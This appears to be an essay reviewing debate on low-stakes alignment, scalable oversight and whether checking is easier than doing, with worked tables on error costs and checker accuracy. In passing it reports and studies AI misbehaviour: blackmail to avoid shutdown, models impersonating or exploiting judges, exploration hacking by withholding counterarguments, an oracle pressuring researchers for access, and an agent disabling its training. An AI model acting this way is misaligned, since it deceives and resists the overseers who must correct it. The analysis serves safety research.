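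A test of this kind is hard to build because somebody has to score it. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a benchmark of research advice and mentions no earlier work on one. It says the scores shouldn't simply rise as models get better at checkable tasks, since the benchmark would then measure general ability. Nobody knows whether advice about an experiment was good until somebody has run the experiment, which could take months. In the regret bound, every decision made in the meantime adds to the latency.

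The tests with human judges have also been separate from the tests that trained models. Carro and colleagues showed that debate can help people but didn't train a model on their verdicts, while the two groups that trained debaters on mathematics used AI judges. A system trained to persuade people might learn to exploit them in a way comparable to impersonating an AI judge, and nobody knows what that would look like or how quickly it would appear.

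The successful experiments had only a solution, a critique and sometimes a reply. They don't test recursive debates, which split each claim into smaller ones and have the strongest proofs behind them. Guan and Hou tried to train models for recursive debate, but those with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters improved no more clearly than their smallest one. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days, which helps explain why few people have tried.

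Finally, almost all the models in these tests were trying to do well. Kenton and colleagues instructed some models to give wrong answers, and training soon overrode the instruction, but they describe this as a mild test. A model that had learned to resist correction might behave differently. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* proposes building such models and counting how many examples of bad behaviour online training needs to remove it. That count would help a lot in judging whether a real deployment is low-stakes, because the latency k assumes that one round of retraining is enough.

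## Has the hard part been reduced or only moved?

Christiano split alignment into a low-stakes problem and the problem of avoiding catastrophes. In the low-stakes problem, retraining deals with new inputs, but developers still have to find a good oversight signal. Researchers disagree about whether this split made alignment easier or only renamed its hardest part.

### What the split achieves

Christiano's argument is partly about how to do research. People who work on all of alignment at once tend to drop every proposal because each fails to handle something. Solving an easier piece is progress, and researchers who get stuck on it would have got stuck on the whole problem anyway. In the low-stakes setting, a good objection also has to describe decisions that actually come up and for which the objective keeps rewarding the wrong output.

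Christiano wrote that with a vaguer target, he might have assumed that a model with a good objective would generalize correctly from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't. He considered that generalization a core difficulty. The low-stakes assumption doesn't remove it, because online training works on unfamiliar inputs only if somebody can judge the outputs.

Buhl and colleagues use the split to choose a deployment that their safety case can cover. They concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes, but they suggest two ways to extend the work to those systems, though they are far from confident in either. A developer could apply the same oversight to candidate actions before the system carries out any of them, and generate many candidates to reduce the regret further. The tools for detecting bad behaviour in training might also produce training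 data that resembles real use closely enough to reduce distribution shift. Generating more candidates helps if errors vary between attempts, but a system that has learned to misbehave in one rare situation may propose the same bad action every time.

The split is a sensible research strategy, then, but this doesn't tell us how hard the remaining problem is.

### The case that the rest is manageable

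Jan Leike has long argued that people can oversee work they couldn't do themselves, because evaluation is easier than generation. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gave the example of a model that writes a whole code base. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can check it much more easily than they could have found it.

In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike reported that models had become much better behaved during 2025, even as companies expanded reinforcement learning. His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third scores the result. Simple fixes worked well. To reduce agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, Anthropic added example data, training prompts and synthetic data for its reward model, and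 the measured rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Leike also acknowledged that researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can still read and understand what models produce. He said Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit from reasoning, so the company's methods had nothing to improve. Later in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't tested whether the gains from its automated researchers' methods would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters for online training because that training never stops.

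Leike thinks developers can work around the problem that fuzzy tasks pose. Agents could try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones, and researchers could collect examples of good research taste for training. He added that researchers spend only a small part of their time on decisions based on taste. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a decision that takes an hour can determine the topic of the next month's experiments. In April, Leike (2026) himself wrote that most alignment research isn't very crisp and takes taste to evaluate.

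Jacob Pfau, who works on the debate safety case, raised a different worry in a comment on Leike's post. An agent that has produced far more research than any person may develop an intuition it can't explain about what is worth trying. Developers would have to let that intuition guide the research or give up much of the agent's productivity. Online training on human judgements might then make the agent worse at its job.

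A retrospective comment on Christiano's original essay makes a much stronger claim than Leike does. The commenter thinks existing techniques are good enough to declare victory on low-stakes alignment, and therefore considers outer alignment mostly solved. The commenter gives no error rate or test to support this, but notes that many accounts of AI risk now rely on deceptive systems that change the world abruptly and irreversibly. That shift in what people fear is poor evidence that low-stakes alignment has been solved. The claim is plausible for tasks that people judge well, but for harder tasks it conflicts with Leike's report and with the experiments in which models learned to exploit weak judges.

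Models' behaviour also has to improve fast enough to offset rising stakes. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough. Under the regret bound, the long-run average loss per decision can be as high as ρε. If a new model makes half as many uncorrected errors but each can do four times the damage, that limit doubles.

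Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger makes a similar distinction between present and future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current models pretty well aligned but said he was still very worried. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, he wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Optimists also tend to say the outcome depends on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and significant investment in safety.

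### Are the worst errors the easiest to see?

If Buhl and colleagues are right that people may be less likely to miss a mistake when it is more serious, a fairly high error rate is less alarming than the regret bound implies. A developer could even argue that a deployment is low-stakes *because* the oversight signal catches the worst errors.

Suppose that in a million decisions, a system makes 9,000 minor errors that cost one cent each, 900 moderate ones that cost ten cents, and 100 serious ones that cost a dollar. Reviewers miss 2,000 of these 10,000 errors.

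| What reviewers miss | Minor | Moderate | Serious | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only minor errors | 1,980 | 20 | 0 | $21.80 |
| A fifth of each kind | 1,800 | 180 | 20 | $56 |
| All the moderate and serious errors | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | $200 |

The error rate is 0.2% in every row, and the bound would allow a loss of $2,000. So if the conjecture is true, the bound may be far too pessimistic.

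The conjecture fits mistakes that do visible damage quickly, such as GPT-4o's flattery. It fits safety research less well, because the damage from a lenient test for dishonesty may come long after reviewers approve the test. Training may also weaken the pattern, since the serious errors that remain will be the ones that looked fine. Buhl and colleagues don't rely on the conjecture in their main argument, which seems wise until someone tests it.

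### Is checking easier than doing?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks people believe that checking a solution is easier than finding one because they have the wrong problems in mind. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the belief to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Most experts believe that checking a solution to a problem in NP can be far easier than finding one. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anybody can write one, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it halts.

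Christiano replied that delegating work doesn't require judging every possible answer. If he asked for a program that halts and got one he couldn't understand, he would send it back. He thought everyday experience was a better guide. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit it.

Wentworth answered that these examples seem easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. He argued that if missing a flaw carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write one either, and that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Low stakes strengthen Christiano's reply, because developers can penalise the cases they catch and retrain. But this doesn't help with faults that reviewers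 have no chance of catching.

They disagreed more specifically about software security. Christiano accepted that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary code is secure than to write secure code. He said this was because a verifier has to search everywhere, while an attacker can hide a flaw in one place. But he argued that people can usually confirm a real flaw easily once it is pointed out, and that AI systems could point it out. He asked for examples of flaws that are hard to confirm even then. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation.

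Wentworth thought people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any was weak evidence. He pointed to juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers explain each other's mistakes to them. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and settling disputes about software by carrying out the attack.

This is a good answer for software, but safety researchers often can't run the equivalent test without giving a dangerous system a chance to do harm. Another participant objected that confirming flaws one at a time doesn't show that none remain. Debate has the same difficulty when an honest debater knows an argument is flawed but can't find the flaw.

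### How good does the checker have to be?

In another exchange, Wentworth argued that only a tiny fraction of the possible ten-page documents a human evaluator would accept as a good alignment proposal would actually be good, because being good is an additional, complicated requirement. To illustrate this, another participant supposed that 2^200 possible proposals look promising and 2^100 of them are correct. A randomly chosen promising proposal would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct, and selecting harder for a promising appearance wouldn't improve those odds.

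Christiano objected that the same argument applies to people, who still manage to do good work. Wentworth replied that people can examine their own reasoning and make it clear to others, while it might be easier for an AI system to fake understandable reasoning than to use it. They traced their disagreement to Wentworth's claim that evaluation isn't easier than generation until the evaluator is almost perfect, which Christiano thought was obviously wrong.

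A simple calculation shows when each of them would be right. The table shows the chance that an approved proposal is sound, assuming a checker approves all sound proposals and a small share of unsound ones.

| Share of proposals that are sound | Checker approves 10% of unsound ones | Checker approves 1% of unsound ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% |

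If a tenth of proposals are sound, a better checker makes approved work fairly trustworthy, as Christiano expects. If only one in a million is sound, the same improvement is almost useless, and the checker has to be nearly perfect. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often AI systems do sound work before anyone checks it. Training can lower that rate by teaching a system to produce unsound proposals that the checker approves.

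Leike took a position between them. He wrote that training on human feedback should be enough for a first automated alignment researcher if people could avoid accepting any bad proposals, but he thought they probably couldn't. He relied instead on a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at generating them.

### When nobody notices the fault

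In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (June 2024), Wentworth expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find faults that made his life worse and were worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to correct them. He expects the alignment work that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way.

One commenter, unlike Wentworth, had mostly discovered clever design choices in popular products. Another said that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, who doesn't think that checking is easy in general. Wentworth replied that he needs only one property that is both hard to verify and necessary for survival, such as whether a system is strategically deceptive. Low stakes give overseers more chances to notice such a property, but they don't help if every decision looks fine.

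In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (August 2022), Wentworth argues that people can probably fix alignment problems if they can see them and keep trying, so the dangerous cases are the ones where this process fails. He thinks training on human feedback makes failure more likely by hiding problems, and Wen and colleagues' experiment with hurried judges supports this view.

Christiano sees more value in training on human feedback. He thinks it has moved the field from models that nobody had tried to align to models that fail because evaluators make mistakes or because the stakes are high. Researchers can study those failures and build better methods on top of the basic one. Critics of Wentworth's argument add that trial and error works to varying degrees, because fields differ in how quickly they get feedback and how good it is. Researchers can sometimes find useful small-scale tests for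 a problem that seems impossible to test.

### What a perfect judge cannot reinforce

Even with perfect oversight, a judge can reward only what a system does. Suppose a system uses a good strategy once in a thousand attempts. In a million attempts, the judge will see it about a thousand times, and training can make it more common. If the system uses the strategy once in a billion attempts, the judge has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it at all in the same million attempts.

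This can happen because the system never thinks of the strategy. In *exploration hacking*, the system instead deliberately avoids certain well-rewarded behaviour during training so that the behaviour is never reinforced. For example, a debater might know a counterargument that exposes a false claim but withhold it, so the judge reaches the wrong conclusion. UK AISI points out that exploration hacking can be dangerous even if every strategy that earns the maximum reward is safe, because the system isn't using one of those strategies. Christiano's definition assumes that a system sometimes acts at random, but random words are very unlikely to form a good counterargument.

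Buhl and colleagues' safety case therefore requires *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that a system isn't passing up high rewards by leaving some strategies untried. Without them, a developer who sees rewards level off can't tell whether the debaters are playing as well as they can. Buhl and colleagues think this is an easier target than ruling out scheming, which is hard to define, because the developer only has to compare the system's reward with what it could have earned.

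One proposed test for exploration hacking compares the system in training with a weaker model that the developer trusts. If the trusted model makes 100 attempts at each problem and its best attempts score 0.9 on average, while the system scores 0.7, the system is probably failing to explore something. But a system that scores 0.9 could also be failing to explore, because a more capable system might have been able to score 0.95. Another idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater doesn't lose much reward, this is some evidence that it wasn't exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and they strongly expect to need new methods that examine a model's internals.

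Exploration guarantees help little if the reward is bad. More thorough exploration might only have led the model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment to impersonate the judge sooner. Better exploration therefore can't replace good oversight, which also needs adequate exploration.

### When the other assumptions fail

The argument can also fail if updates are slow. If a company runs a thousand copies of a system and fifty keep the old weights for a week, those fifty keep making mistakes that training has already corrected in the others. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the developer updates the system often enough and can update every copy effectively.

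Training can also get stuck on a mediocre strategy without any deception, and Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that it won't. Debate may be especially vulnerable because a system might need an enormous step-by-step argument to defend something it learned from many examples, and training may not find that argument in a reasonable time.

The developer may also misjudge the stakes. In Buhl and colleagues' plan, one copy of the AI does research in an isolated data centre, and a second copy, the oracle, advises researchers on what to study. The oracle can't run code, but it might persuade or blackmail researchers into giving it more access. It would need its own safety case, and the developer would have to show that the two copies aren't more dangerous together. Staff might stop following the safety procedures, so Buhl and colleagues suggest regular external verification. They also want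 evidence that the research agent won't disable online training. An accurate judge of research papers wouldn't detect most of these failures.

### Where the difficulty went

The split reduces the problem when people can judge the work accurately before much damage accumulates, because retraining handles unusual inputs. Developers needed a good way to judge the work anyway, so the split didn't create that difficulty. They still need exploration and timely updates, but they can at least work on these separately from deciding what to reward.

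For safety research, the split mostly moves the problem. The developer has to judge whether the research is right and whether the setting is low-stakes. Both judgments can be fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and a mistake about the research can make the developer misjudge the stakes of the next system. I would still rather have the problem in this form, because researchers can measure parts of it with planted errors and known answers, but assuming low stakes does not solve it.

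### What would change each side's mind?

Most of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate.

| Question | Evidence for the optimists | Evidence for the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Can people confirm a fault once somebody points it out? | Non-specialists quickly confirm nearly all real faults | Many real faults take specialists days to confirm |
| Does longer checking make honest work the easier way to win approval? | Systems trained against patient, well-informed judges do sound work | They keep finding convincing but wrong answers |
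| Do people notice severe errors more often? | Reviewers miss fewer errors as severity rises, even after training | The pattern disappears or reverses after training |
| Can developers detect exploration hacking? | Tests catch models that researchers built to do it | Those models pass the tests |

Christiano thought that when people evaluate work briefly, fooling them is obviously easier than doing good work. With long evaluations and informed critics, he expected good work to rapidly become the easier option, depending on the kind of work. Researchers could test this by training systems against judges who have different amounts of time and help.

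Wentworth thinks his disagreement with Christiano is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because it requires detailed investigations of many different things. A fair test would involve picking delegated projects at random and having experts search each one for important faults that the customer had missed. Wentworth should become more optimistic about delegation if the experts rarely found any, and Christiano should become less optimistic if they usually did.

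Other parts of the dispute are about priorities and terminology. People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether to study the low-stakes problem first, or whether a method that works only on tasks people understand counts as a solution.

Results from current models may also not carry over to stronger ones. In 2022 Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in advance, and gave better than even odds that they could do the same for deceptive alignment if it emerged. But he also described how such tests might mislead: training with human evaluators could keep systems up to about human level from trying to overpower the evaluators, and fail only with more capable systems.
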